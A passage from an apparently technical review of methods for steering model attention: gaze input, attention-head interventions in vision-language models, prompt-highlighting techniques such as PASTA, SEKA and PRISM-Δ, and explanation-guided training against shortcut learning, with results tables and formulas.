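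Users can also steer a model with their gaze, without a drawing or a phrase. In *Voila-A*, Yan, Ji and colleagues (2024) built a vision-language model for headsets that track the wearer's eyes. The wearer may look at one object among many and ask "what is this?". The system turns the gaze into a heatmap and, in one part of the network, adds information from it only to the keys, not the values. The gaze therefore affects how much attention each part of the picture receives, but not the content taken from it.

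Gaze recordings are expensive, so Yan and colleagues trained Voila-A on mouse movements that annotators had made while describing pictures aloud. They thinned out the mouse traces until their average heatmap resembled one from real gazes, and used GPT-4 to write roughly 70,000 questions and answers for them. For the final test, 16 people wore a gaze tracker in everyday settings and asked questions about what they saw. Voila-A's answers beat those of two earlier models, with GPT-4 as the main judge.

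This is the closest any of these model experiments came to letting users choose the region, but the test favoured well-aimed gazes. The researchers kept only 100 questions, 22% of the raw material, partly by requiring that each question match the gaze. The published test therefore doesn't show how well the system works when someone asks about one thing while looking at another, even though people's gaze in the recordings often left the object towards the end of a question.

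### Finding the heads that follow the description

Alpha-CLIP, SteerViT and Voila-A all need training before use, but other methods work on an existing model without extra training. *Prompt Highlighter* (2023), for example, lets a user highlight parts of the input to a vision-language model. Gandikota and Bau examined the mechanism more closely, asking which attention heads determine what part of a picture the model describes.

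They used comic strips with six panels in a row, because a strip makes it clear which region a description belongs to. They asked Qwen3-VL-8B about each panel in turn ("What is happening in the k-th panel from the left?") and recorded where each of its 1,152 heads attended just before the answer began. A head's gaze score is

gaze score = (1/6) Σₖ A(k, k)

where A(k, j) is the total attention weight the head puts on panel j when the question is about panel k, averaged over 500 strips. The score uses only the cases where the two numbers agree.

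Three hypothetical heads show how the score works. A head that always puts 0.6 of its attention on the panel in question scores 0.6. A head that puts 0.1 on every panel, whatever the question, scores 0.1. A third head puts only 0.01 of its attention on the picture, all of it on the right panel, and scores 0.01. Gandikota and Bau chose not to rescale the weights because rescaling would rank this third head first, although it takes almost nothing from the picture.

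Most heads scored below 0.05, and a few scored above 0.5. The 100 highest-scoring heads were concentrated in layers 20 to 28 of 36. When the model described a whole strip without being asked about any particular panel, attention in these heads stayed on the panel being described and moved to the next within a few words of the description moving on. When the researchers asked for the panels in reverse order, attention followed that order. A random set of other heads did not show this pattern.

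### Pushing attention onto one panel

A head could follow the description without influencing it. To test for influence, Gandikota and Bau changed the attention scores in the 100 heads before the softmax turns them into weights:

score + δ for image tokens in the chosen panel

score − δ for image tokens in every other panel

With δ = 10, this multiplies the chosen panel's exponentials by about 22,000 and divides those of the other panels by the same factor. In the main experiments, δ was so large that the other panels received no attention in these heads. The researchers did not change the scores of text tokens, but a head's weights sum to one, so by this formula such a large boost also takes nearly all of the head's attention away from the text.

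The test used 500 new strips from an image generator, with a different scene in each panel. For each strip, the model answered the question "What is the main action or event happening in this comic strip?" six times, with its attention directed to a different panel each time. Another AI model, Claude Sonnet, picked the panel that each answer described best. Nonsensical answers counted as failures, and random guessing would succeed 16.7% of the time.

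| Heads changed | Answers matching the chosen panel |
|---|---|
| 100 with the highest gaze scores | 83.1% |
| 100 that attend most to the picture as a whole | 69.0% |
| 100 whose attention is most concentrated | 60.2% |
| 100 others from the later layers | 14.6% |
| All 1,152 | 0.9% |

Changing all the heads destroyed the model's ability to produce sensible text. Changing too few gave only partial control, with an accuracy of 36% for five heads. Accuracy peaked at 100 heads and fell to 73% at 200. It was 33% when the strength of the push was δ = 1, but stayed between 77% and 83% from δ = 10 upwards. Across five wordings of the question, accuracy ranged from 65% to 83%.

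The control with other heads is less clear-cut than it looks in the table. When Gandikota and Bau drew the 100 control heads from the half of the model with below-median gaze scores, instead of from the later layers, 38.6% of the answers matched the chosen panel. That is less than half the main result, but it means some heads outside the selected set can also redirect the answer.

Attention can also be redirected during an answer. While the model described a strip, the researchers moved the target to another panel every 50 tokens, in a scrambled order. The order of the descriptions followed the schedule closely, with a rank correlation of 0.87. When a second AI judge matched the same descriptions to panels without knowing the schedule, the correlation was 0.59. The model kept numbering its descriptions "1, 2, 3", so the numbers no longer matched the panels and would have misled a user who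 relied on them.

These experiments measure whether the model describes the target panel. The question asked about the whole strip, so describing only the fifth panel is a poor answer, but it counts as a success if the fifth panel was the target. A second task is closer to a real use. The model was asked "What is happening in this panel of the comic strip?" without being told which panel. The pushed attention supplied the missing information, and 79.4% of the descriptions matched the chosen panel. In both tasks the experimenters picked every target, working through the panels in turn, so the results don't show whether a user would pick a useful one.

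### Photographs and other models

Photographs have no panels, so Gandikota and Bau used the boxes that people have drawn around each object in the COCO collection. They pushed attention in the same 100 heads onto one box and asked the model, "What is the main object in this part of the image?" They counted an answer as right if it named the object in the box.

| Object size | Selected heads | Other heads |
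|---|---|---|
| Large (over 96 × 96 pixels) | 80.3% | 36.6% |
| Medium | 76.2% | 19.4% |
| Small | 61.7% | 18.6% |
| Overall | 76.5% | 25.9% |

Heads found with comic strips also work on photographs, which is impressive. But the overall figure leaves out about 8,300 of the 10,300 small objects in the collection, because the researchers excluded boxes of less than 750 pixels, which cover only a few image tokens. The experiments with enlarged crops showed that users have the most reason to direct the model when objects are small.

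The method does not work on every model. For each one, Gandikota and Bau report the result with the best number of heads:

| Model | Selected heads | Other heads |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 83.1% | 14.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 72.9% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 70.2% | 12.0% |
| Ovis1.5-8B | 68.7% | 13.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 68.6% | 1.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 66.2% | 0.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 62.7% | 31.0% |
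| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 39.0% | 13.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 35.3% | 26.7% |
| Bunny-3B | 8.3% | 0.0% |

These figures slightly overstate performance, because the researchers chose the number of heads using the same 500 strips they used for the score. The best number varied from 10 in the smallest Qwen3-VL model to 500 in the largest, so anyone steering a new model has to search for it again.

Gandikota and Bau offer a hypothesis to explain the failures. A vision-language model contains a vision encoder, which turns the picture into tokens, and a language model, which reads them. The makers of the models that respond well trained both parts together, while the makers of LLaVA and Bunny kept a ready-made encoder fixed. Such an encoder may produce tokens that describe the picture as a whole but don't separate its regions well enough for heads to select one. A comparison of Bunny and Ovis supports this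 idea, since both use the same type of encoder, fixed in Bunny and trained further in Ovis. But the two also have different language models, and the LLaVA models take in pictures at lower resolution. Testing the hypothesis would require training the same model both ways.

### The right object and the wrong answer

Vankadaru and DuTell tested whether moving a model's attention onto the object that matters would improve its answers. They used three models, LLaVA-NeXT, LLaVA-1.5 and the closely related BakLLaVA. In each model, they selected the 20 attention heads that contribute most to its answer about the picture and moved their attention onto the unexpected object, such as the pirate's eagle.

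They measured the effect as a margin, the model's score for the picture's answer minus its score for the expected one. A rise of 1 in this margin makes the picture's answer about 2.7 times as likely relative to the expected one.

| Change in margin | LLaVA-NeXT | LLaVA-1.5 | BakLLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention on the unexpected object | +1.07 | +0.82 | +1.45 |
| Attention on a random region | +0.15 | −0.08 | −0.07 |
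| Size comparisons: attention on the resized object | −0.93 | −0.28 | −0.93 |

With the unexpected objects, steering moved the models towards the answer in the picture, while steering to a random region of the same size had little effect. LLaVA models responded here even though their gaze heads gave such weak control. Shifting a model between two given answers is a much smaller change than making it describe another part of the picture.

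The size-comparison pictures show an object at an unusual size relative to something else. When Vankadaru and DuTell steered attention to the resized object, where a user would naturally point, all three models moved away from the correct answer. When they steered it to the surroundings instead, which contained the object for comparison, the margin rose on two of the three. This is probably because a model needs information about both objects to compare their sizes, and extra attention on one leaves less for the other.

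The good results also depended on knowing the answer in advance. The researchers outlined the unexpected object by giving a segmentation program the correct answer, such as "eagle" for the picture of the pirate. A user who doesn't know what is on the pirate's shoulder could still point there, but for many questions finding the right place is the hard part.

The benefit almost disappeared on ordinary photographs. Vankadaru and DuTell used NaturalBench, in which every yes/no question comes with two photographs that have opposite answers, so the answer a model gives without seeing a picture is right for one photograph and wrong for the other. The three models were 22 to 37 points less accurate when the photograph contradicted that answer. Moving attention onto the object named in the question changed their accuracy on these photographs by less than one point. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.9 points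 on POPE, a test that asks whether an object is present, and did not change on two other standard tests.

Two features of NaturalBench help explain this. Without a picture, the models' answers mostly reflected a bias toward yes or toward no, and better information about the object does little to correct such a bias. About three-quarters of the questions in a sample concerned a relation between things, so directing attention to a single object may have had the same drawback as in the size comparisons.

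The researchers also tried strengthening the heads that carry the picture's answer, without choosing a region. Across nine models, tripling the deviation of each head's output from its average corrected 12% to 33% of the wrong answers on the unexpected-object pictures. On a second collection, strengthening these heads worked better than strengthening random ones in only five of the nine models, and it made more correct answers wrong than the researchers' preset limit allowed.

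### Spatial relations and side effects

Questions about left and right, above and below, or in front and behind also depend on at least two objects. In *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction*, Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski (2026) improved the answers to such questions by amplifying what certain attention heads had already computed, without the user selecting a region.

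To find the heads, they took pairs of pictures with the same two objects in swapped positions. They copied one head's output from the first picture into the model's run on the second and checked whether the answer changed to the one for the first picture. Very few heads had a large effect. In Ministral3-3B, disabling 7 of the 832 heads in the language part removed more than 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. But those 7 heads could not do the task alone. Across the models, performance stayed below half of its normal level until at least 71% of the heads were working. So a small set of heads can control a result that most of the heads help to compute. This is also a plausible reading of the gaze-head experiments.

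For each selected head, Stöhr and colleagues computed its average output μ and a direction v of length 1, which points from its average output for one answer, such as "right", to its average output for the opposite one, "left". While the model runs, they replace the head's output h with

h + α ⟨h − μ, v⟩ v

The term in angle brackets measures how far the output for this picture leans towards "left". If it leans by 0.2 and α is 2.75, the value used in the experiments, the formula adds 0.55 and the lean becomes 0.75. An output close to the average hardly changes. The formula pushes an output that leans the wrong way further in that direction, so the method can help only if the heads are right more often than the model's final answer.

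Average accuracy rose by 7.9 points from 69.4% for Gemma3-4B, by 6.5 points from 85% for Ministral3-3B, and by 1.4 points from 96.5% for InternVL3.5-4B. The gains were uneven. Ministral's F1 score rose by 24 points on front-or-behind questions about real objects but fell by 2.3 points on above-or-below questions about computer-generated objects. Unlike Gandikota and Bau's experiments, these experiments measure accuracy, but the method needs labelled examples of the relation in question to compute μ and v.

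Stöhr and colleagues compared their method with ScalingVis and AdaptVis, which adjust how every attention head in the model's language part spreads its attention over the picture. Both raised Gemma's accuracy on spatial questions by 4.1 points but barely changed the accuracy of the other two models. Some of their apparent gains were not real improvements. On one set of front-or-behind questions, Gemma's F1 score rose by 8.4 points while its accuracy fell by 0.2, because it divided its answers more evenly between the two options without getting more of them right.

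The wider changes also hurt performance more on other tasks. On three sets of general questions about pictures, ScalingVis lowered Gemma's F1 score by 1.0 to 4.0 points on average and by 14.3 points in the worst case. Amplifying the single head selected in Gemma changed those averages by at most 0.3 points. The same method lowered Ministral's and InternVL's scores by up to 1.9 points, which is small but not negligible for a model whose users mostly ask general questions.

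## Model experiments: making language models weigh chosen text more

People who prompt a language model often know which words matter most, such as an instruction at the end of a long document or the one sentence that corrects an outdated fact, but the model may give those words too little weight. Researchers have tried to fix this by shifting the model's attention to the chosen words, much as Gandikota and Bau steered a model towards one comic panel. Users could instead write a clearer prompt, so steering is worth the trouble only if it works better than that.

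### Turning down the rest of the prompt

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, introduced PASTA, short for "post-hoc attention steering approach". The user highlights part of the prompt, and PASTA reduces the attention that selected heads pay to everything else. In those heads, it multiplies the weight of every other token by a small number α, then rescales the weights so that they sum to one again. Guardieiro and colleagues note that this is equivalent to changing the scores before the softmax:

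score (unchanged) for highlighted tokens

score + log α for all other tokens

Zhang and colleagues set α to 0.01, which has a natural logarithm of about −4.6. Suppose a head spreads its attention equally over ten tokens, giving each a weight of 0.10, and the user highlights one. Multiplying the other nine weights by α reduces them to 0.001 each, so the ten weights sum to 0.109. Dividing each weight by 0.109 makes them sum to 1 again, which gives the highlighted token a weight of about 0.92 and the others about 0.009 each. Setting α to zero hid the rest of the prompt from these heads completely and made the answers worse.

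To choose the heads, Zhang and colleagues steered each one separately on small training sets from several tasks and kept those that ranked near the top on every task. LLaMA-7B, one of their two models, has 1,024 heads, so testing each head on 1,000 examples from each of four tasks takes about four million runs. The search only has to be done once per model. They recommend steering 50 to 150 heads. Steering every head gave worse results than not steering at all.

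### Highlighting compared with better prompts

Zhang and colleagues tested PASTA on four tasks. In two of them, the prompt was a short biography followed by an instruction, and they highlighted the instruction. The model had to give the person's occupation in JSON, a structured data format, in one task and replace "she" and "he" with "they" in the other. In BiasBios, the model had to choose a person's occupation from 28 options, and they highlighted the biography's first sentence, which mentions the occupation. In CounterFact, the prompt contained an old fact and a new one that contradicted it, for example that Kevin Garnett used to play basketball but now plays baseball. They highlighted the new fact, and the model succeeded if it gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one.

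The table shows the results for LLaMA-7B, in percent. "Three examples" means that the prompt began with three solved cases.

| Task | Plain prompt | Asterisks around the highlight | Three examples | PASTA, heads chosen on other tasks | PASTA, heads chosen on all four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid JSON | 60.0 | 18.6 | 84.9 | 88.2 | 96.6 |
| Pronouns changed | 71.8 | 39.1 | 59.1 | 83.7 | 96.4 |
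| BiasBios | 87.4 | 90.6 | 88.8 | 93.5 | 95.3 |
| CounterFact | 58.5 | 57.7 | 87.5 | 98.8 | 99.6 |

The second-to-last column is the fairer test of PASTA, because a user with a new task has no labelled examples for choosing heads. PASTA still beat every kind of prompt in the table. Asterisks made results much worse on the two instruction tasks. Zhang and colleagues think this may be because such markers were rare in the training data.

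Rewording the instruction worked much better than marking it. Rephrasing it without changing its meaning raised the average score across both models and both instruction tasks from 47.9% to 67.1%. PASTA raised the score to 83.5% with the original wording, so rephrasing alone achieved more than half of that gain. PASTA with the rephrased instruction reached 86.9%.

### Boosting an instruction in every head

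Guardieiro and colleagues avoid the search for heads with InstABoost, which adds the same constant B to the scores of the instruction's tokens in every head of every layer. They tuned B so that it multiplied the exponentials of those scores by between 1 and 20. In the ten-token example, a factor of 20 would give the highlighted token a weight of 20/29, or 0.69, compared with 0.92 under PASTA. This smaller increase may explain why steering every head worked here, although the two studies also used different models.

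Guardieiro and colleagues analyse the method with a simplified model of attention, in which m rules from the instruction compete with k rules from the rest of the prompt. After the boost, each competing rule has a weight of

1 / (m eᴮ + k)

Before the boost, this weight was 1/(m + k). With one instruction rule, nine competing rules and eᴮ = 20, the boost lowers it from 1/10 to 1/29. Text that contradicts the instruction would have to be 2.9 times as strong to override it. But the boost also lowers the weight of text the model needs for its answer by the same factor.

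The experiment compared InstABoost with PASTA and with a method that raises the instruction's attention scores whenever its share of attention falls below a set minimum. The model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the figures are success rates in percent.

| Task | Instruction alone | PASTA | Minimum share | InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with a given emotion | 69.3 | 82.3 | 92.7 | 88.0 |
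| Answer as a seeker of power or wealth | 86.0 | 88.5 | 79.0 | 92.5 |
| Continue a text without toxicity | 64.0 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| Answer factual questions correctly | 62.5 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 62.5 |

Steering helped when the model could follow the instruction but often did not, as with the emotions. It did not help with factual questions, where the instruction was to give the correct answer and paying more attention to it could not supply a missing fact.

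### Why editing attention slows the model

An attention head computes a weight for every pair of tokens, so a prompt of 4,362 tokens produces a table of about 19 million weights per head. FlashAttention, a widely used program for computing attention, avoids storing the whole table by working through the prompt in blocks, keeping running totals and discarding each block's weights after using them. PASTA changes the weights after the model has computed them, so the software must store the full table and loses the benefit of FlashAttention.

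In *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested PASTA on Qwen3-8B with prompts of that average length. It raised the time per prompt from 0.55 to 1.58 seconds and nearly doubled peak memory. Zhang and colleagues had written on PASTA's software page that the method needs "no increase in inference time", which may be true compared with software that stores the full table anyway, but not compared with FlashAttention.

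### Editing the keys instead

Li and colleagues avoid the problem by intervening earlier. They change the keys of the highlighted tokens, and with them the attention scores, so FlashAttention can run as usual. Their method is called SEKA, for "spectral editing key amplification". In simplified form, it replaces the key k with

k′ = k + g P k

Here P is a matrix that keeps only the part of the key lying along certain learned directions, and g sets the strength. Suppose the key is (2, 1), P keeps only the first number, and g is 0.5. The new key is then (3, 1). Without the division by √d, the score for a query of (1, 1) rises from 3 to 4, but the score for a query of (−1, 1) falls from −1 to −2. The effect therefore depends on the query, and highlighting a token can reduce the attention it receives.

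Li and colleagues learned the directions from short generated texts. For example, they paired a sentence about a portfolio manager allocating capital across equities and bonds with a question whose answer is "capital", then with an unrelated question about a climate model, and recorded the keys for "capital" each time. In some heads, mostly in the middle and later layers, the keys shifted in a consistent direction when the question was relevant. SEKA amplifies these directions only in heads where the shift is large enough. A variant, AdaSEKA, learns directions from four datasets and mixes them to suit each prompt. Two of the four are the training portions of CounterFact and BiasBios, so AdaSEKA has an advantage on those tests.

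Ge, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-Δ*, changed how the directions are learned. They take the difference between the relevant and the irrelevant case before looking for the strongest directions:

Ω = Hᵀ (H⁺ − H⁻) / N

Each row of H holds the key from one of N examples without a question. H⁺ holds the keys with a relevant question, and H⁻ holds the keys with an irrelevant one. Anything that affects the keys equally with either question cancels out. PRISM-Δ also gives each head a weight that grows with the size of its shift, whereas SEKA either edits a head or leaves it alone. An optional version also edits the value vectors.

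Both teams used newer models than Zhang and colleagues did. Their scoring rule for pronouns also penalises a model for leaving out the rest of the text. Scores are percentages.

| Model and task | Plain prompt | Asterisks | PASTA | SEKA | AdaSEKA | PRISM-Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, CounterFact | 39.0 | 56.2 | 92.7 | 99.1 | 99.0 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, BiasBios | 76.1 | 80.6 | 86.3 | 88.7 | 88.5 | 89.6 |
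| Qwen3-8B, pronouns | 98.0 | 98.1 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 99.7 | 99.4 |
| Gemma3-4B, CounterFact | 55.0 | 57.6 | 78.4 | 98.0 | 98.7 | 98.1 |
| Gemma3-4B, BiasBios | 89.9 | 91.0 | 82.6 | 92.4 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| Gemma3-4B, pronouns | 41.3 | 38.9 | 67.4 | 81.5 | 93.8 | 89.1 |

The largest gains are on CounterFact, but almost any strengthening of the highlighted text seems to work there. When Li and colleagues replaced SEKA's learned directions with random ones in the same heads, Qwen3-4B still scored 95%, compared with 99% for the learned directions and 45% without steering. On the pronoun task, the same model scored slightly lower with random directions than with the plain prompt.

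Elsewhere the advantage over simple marking can be small. On BiasBios, asterisks alone raised Qwen3-14B from 85.2% to 90.9%, ahead of PASTA at 88.5% and SEKA at 90.3%, while PRISM-Δ reached 91.7%. The Qwen3 models evidently respond to asterisks in a way LLaMA-7B did not. These were base models, not trained to follow instructions. Ge and colleagues also tested three instruction-tuned models, and the gap on CounterFact remained. Plain prompts scored between 55% and 68%, and PRISM-Δ scored about 99%.

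Li and colleagues' measurements show how much cheaper it is to edit keys than to edit weights:

| Method | Seconds per prompt | Peak memory, ten prompts at once |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.55 | 27.6 GB |
| PASTA | 1.58 | 50.8 GB |
| SEKA | 0.58 | 27.7 GB |
| AdaSEKA | 0.82 | 43.2 GB |

Ge and colleagues timed PRISM-Δ on different hardware, where it made the model 26% slower and used almost no extra memory. Preparing it for a new model takes three to eight minutes on one graphics processor.

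Finding the right strength takes more work. Ge and colleagues chose the strength g separately for each model and task, using examples with known answers, and the best values ranged from 0.05 to 6. For Gemma3-12B on the pronoun task, however, the best value was −0.3, so the model did better when the method weakened the supposedly relevant directions in the highlighted text. A user with a new task and no labelled examples would have to guess the strength.

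### What too much emphasis does to the answer

The JSON task shows that a model can follow a highlighted instruction but neglect the rest of the prompt. For GPT-J, the other model in Zhang and colleagues' study, steering raised the share of valid JSON from 28.8% to 91.5% but lowered the share of answers with the right occupation from 25.1% to 18.6%. The occupation was in the biography, and PASTA had reduced the model's attention to that text in favor of the formatting instruction. With the rephrased instruction, the steered model got the occupation right 68.1% of the time, so the loss of accuracy depended heavily on the wording.

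Guardieiro and colleagues found the same fault in the method that guarantees the instruction a minimum share of attention. They told the model to answer as if it felt sad and asked it to define art. With a minimum of 20%, it gave a mournful definition. With 40%, it wrote only about being sad and did not define art. InstABoost still produced a relevant answer at nearly its strongest setting, although the writing became less fluent.

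Editing keys can also make the text repetitive. Ge and colleagues measured fluency by how varied the two- and three-word sequences in the output were. On BiasBios with Qwen3-4B, the score fell from 4.64 without steering to 3.68 with SEKA and 4.13 with PRISM-Δ. An AI judge rated coherence from 1 to 5, giving 4.28 without steering, 3.15 with SEKA and 3.78 with PRISM-Δ. Editing the values as well raised PRISM-Δ's coherence rating to 4.05 with almost no change in accuracy. On CounterFact, however, it lowered Gemma3-12B's accuracy from 98.9% to 93.4%, which Ge and colleagues could not explain.

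### Capital letters

All these methods need access to the model's internal calculations. People who use a commercial model through a website do not have that access, but they can still change the typography of their prompts. In *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (August 2026) tested how language models respond when only the capitalisation of a prompt changes. They used questions on science, general knowledge and reading comprehension, and changed the case of the words that the benchmark had labelled as the answer.

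In Qwen2.5-7B, writing these words in capitals raised their share of attention by about 2 percentage points. When the rest of the prompt was in lower case, accuracy rose by 1.85 points. Alternating capitals and small letters, as in "cOrReCt", raised the words' share of attention more, by about 2.8 points, but lowered accuracy by up to 2.9 points. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell by up to 14 points. Dillitzer and colleagues suggest that the odd pattern stands out but makes the word harder for the model to interpret.

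Ordinary capitals were the only pattern that reliably improved accuracy in models that answer directly, with average gains of up to 9 points. In reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, accuracy usually changed by less than half a point. Many current models are reasoning models, so capitals may do little for their users.

In vision-language models, unusual capitalisation in the text drew some attention to the image region that the emphasised words described, but reduced attention to the image as a whole by 12% on average. In one small reasoning model, attention to the image fell by 44% when the prompt combined capitals with alternating letters. Someone who uses capitals to direct such a model to part of a picture may therefore make it rely more on the text.

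### Where the highlights came from

The highlights in these experiments came from the benchmarks, not from people using the models. Any user could mark the final instruction, so that highlight is realistic. The highlights in the other tasks revealed more about the answer. In CounterFact, the highlighted sentence contained the answer, and Dillitzer and colleagues put the answer itself in capitals. A user who knew which words to highlight would usually not need to ask the question.

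Ge and colleagues tested less accurate highlights on BiasBios by letting search programs choose the text to emphasise. The weakest program, which matches words, found 58% of the benchmark's highlight and raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 79.8% to 86.4%. The best found 76% and raised accuracy to 90.9%, compared with 92.4% for the benchmark's own highlight. When they instead replaced a fifth of the highlighted tokens with irrelevant ones, accuracy fell only to 89.8%. Small errors in a highlight therefore seem to do little harm on this task.

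Another test used a prompt with 30 passages, only one of which held the answer. Models tend to overlook such a passage when it is in the middle. Li and colleagues highlighted roughly the middle two-thirds of the passages, which gave little information about where the answer was. SEKA then found more of the answers in the middle, while PASTA generally did worse than no steering. Highlighting all the passages could make SEKA slightly worse at finding answers in the middle. Ge and colleagues used a similar highlight with PRISM-Δ and report gains of about 3 to 6 points, averaged over all positions of the answer. These gains are far smaller than those on CounterFact, where the highlight contained the answer.

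## Training experiments: teaching a model which regions to use

Someone who steers a model at run time has to choose a region for every picture. Explanation-guided learning could avoid this repetition by training the network on regions people have marked as well as on the labels. Its main purpose is to remove shortcuts, which ordinary training does nothing to discourage.

### Adding the marks to the loss

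Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce a number called the loss, which normally measures how wrong its predictions are. Explanation-guided learning adds a term:

loss = prediction error + λ × explanation error

The explanation error measures how far the network's saliency map departs from people's marks, and λ sets how much weight this error gets. When λ is 0, the marks have no effect.

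The idea goes back largely to Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. In their version, people mark only what is irrelevant. Let A(n, d) be 1 if someone has marked pixel d of example n as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. Let g(n, d) be the gradient, with respect to that pixel, of the summed log probabilities of all the classes. Then

explanation error = Σ [A(n, d) × g(n, d)]²

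where the sum runs over all examples and pixels. Training therefore pushes the gradients at marked pixels towards zero. Ross and colleagues did not ask for large gradients in the relevant areas, because these can rightly be small when a network is sure of its answer.

In the boat classifier from the first section, the score has a gradient of 3 for the background. If a user marks the background, a penalty on that gradient adds 9λ to the loss, and training can reduce this penalty by lowering the background's coefficient. The prediction error then pushes up the boat's coefficient, since the classifier still has to recognise boats.

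Ross and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Ordinary training produced 99.6% accuracy on the training images and 55% on the test images. Marking the squares as irrelevant raised test accuracy to about 96%, matching the same kind of network trained on digits without squares.

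The method may not need many marked examples. In a toy task where two rules predicted the label, the network always learned the same one, and penalising that rule made it learn the other. This took about 1,000 marked examples, or 50 if every small batch of training data included some.

Developers usually choose settings like λ by accuracy on held-out data, but if those data contain the same shortcut, this method favours a network that uses it. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the two parts of the loss are about equal in size. If λ is much higher, the network fails to learn from the labels and does no better than guessing.

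### Retraining with mouse clicks

Outlining regions by hand is slow, which *From Attribution to Action* (2025) identifies as the main obstacle to using such methods on a large scale. Some alternatives need no human marks, but they may lead a network to rely on meaningless regions. He and colleagues had people mark regions with clicks instead of outlines.

The system starts with a trained classifier and a pool of images. It selects a batch and shows the user each image with its Grad-CAM map. The user left-clicks the centre of anything the network should use and right-clicks what it should not. The user can also clear the marks with a middle click or leave an image unmarked. After confirming the batch, the user starts the fine-tuning.

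Clicks have no outline, so the system cannot compare them with the map pixel by pixel. For left clicks, the loss measures the distance between the map's centre of mass and the centre of the clicked points. For right clicks, the system divides the map into small areas of similar pixels and adds up the map's values in the clicked areas. These two numbers form the explanation error, which is weighted 0.75, compared with 0.25 for the prediction error.

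The centre of mass constrains the map only loosely. If a map highlights the water equally on both sides of a boat, its centre is on the boat, so left-clicking the boat adds no penalty. The user has to right-click the water as well.

To choose images, the system fits a statistical model to the maps of the unmarked images, with two bell-shaped clusters meant to capture correct features and shortcuts. It then picks the images whose maps are most typical under this model, so that one correction applies to many similar images. Other methods select images that the network is unsure about or that differ from one another. The table shows percent accuracy, averaged over three trials.

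| How the system chose images | Airplane | Boat | Lipstick | Lipstick, no heavy make-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 88.2 | 80.3 | 82.2 | 73.0 |
| At random | 88.4 | 83.0 | 83.0 | 73.1 |
| Least certain predictions | 88.6 | 84.0 | 83.3 | 73.2 |
| Most varied images | 88.7 | 84.7 | 83.6 | 73.2 |
| Most typical maps | 89.0 | 84.8 | 83.7 | 73.4 |

The last column is the best test of whether the network stopped using the shortcut, because these faces have no heavy make-up that it could use to detect lipstick. Accuracy on these faces rose by only 0.3 points. The gain for boats is larger, but the test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs, with the same rivers and seas, so a network could have improved on them while still using the water.

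He and colleagues also asked 16 students with some machine learning experience to retrain a network that started at 81.1% accuracy. Each student spent 45 minutes on each of four versions of the system.

| Marks and images | Seconds per image | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Outlines, random images | 8.7 | 82.0% |
| Clicks, random images | 6.7 | 82.2% |
| Outlines, typical maps | 7.3 | 83.1% |
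| Clicks, typical maps | 5.3 | 84.3% |

Clicking saved about two seconds per image, and 12 of the 16 students preferred it. But with random images, clicking made almost no difference to accuracy, so the choice of images mattered more. All 16 students found the resulting maps from the typical-map versions reasonable, while only five found those from the random versions reasonable. The networks differed in accuracy by only one or two points, so the maps may have made the difference look larger than it was.

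*Where Not to Learn* (2026) also uses light marking, constraining a model's maps with a few clicks or boxes without requiring the whole map to match. But in *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance* (2026), which studies networks that process graphs of connected items, marking a few well-chosen examples generally gave lower accuracy than marking all of them.

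He and colleagues compared their retrained networks with the original network and with one another. They did not report results for a network retrained on the same images without clicks or with random clicks, so some of the gain may have come from the additional training.

### When random marks work just as well

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, ran this kind of control for visual question answering, where a model answers questions about pictures. Such models often guess from the question alone. If "tennis" is the usual answer to questions about sport in the training data, a model can do well without using the picture. The VQA-CPv2 test set reveals this guessing because its answers have different frequencies from those in the training data.

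Two methods, HINT and SCR, had raised accuracy on this test by 8 to 10 points. Both use human marks to make the model's answer more sensitive to the relevant parts of the picture, and researchers had credited the gain to better use of the picture. Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with marks that highlighted the irrelevant regions instead, and with random marks.

| Marks used in training | HINT | SCR |
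|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Human marks | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Reversed marks | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random marks | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| New random marks in every pass through the data | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The improvement did not depend on the human marks. Shrestha and colleagues attribute it to regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. With human marks, accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0% to 73.9% for HINT and 75.9% for SCR. The models relied less on guessing from the question, which helped when the usual answers changed. On a dataset where the usual answers stayed the same, accuracy fell from 64.4% to 61.3% with both methods.

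To confirm this, they replaced the marks with a penalty that pushed the score of every possible answer, right or wrong, towards zero. Applying the penalty to just 1% of the training data gave 48.9% on VQA-CPv2. Human marks made the models somewhat better at finding the right region than the other marks did. Even so, the region with the most influence on a right answer was among the three most relevant in only 30% of cases for HINT and 20% for SCR.

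Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, showed that human marks can contribute more than this. Their method adds four terms to the loss:

- Sufficiency: the model should answer correctly when it sees only the marked parts.
- Uncertainty: it should give every answer the same probability when it sees only the unmarked parts.
- Invariance: its map should give the unmarked parts scores near zero.
- Alignment: its map should match the human marks.

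Training with human marks raised accuracy from 36.8% to 43.8% on computer-generated scenes with changed answer frequencies, while random marks lowered it to 33.3%. Regularisation alone therefore cannot explain the gain, but it may account for part of it, since hiding random parts of the picture during training, without any marks, gave 39.1%. The gains over ordinary training were about 3 and 2.5 points on two collections of photographs, and 1.1 points on the generated scenes with a stronger model.

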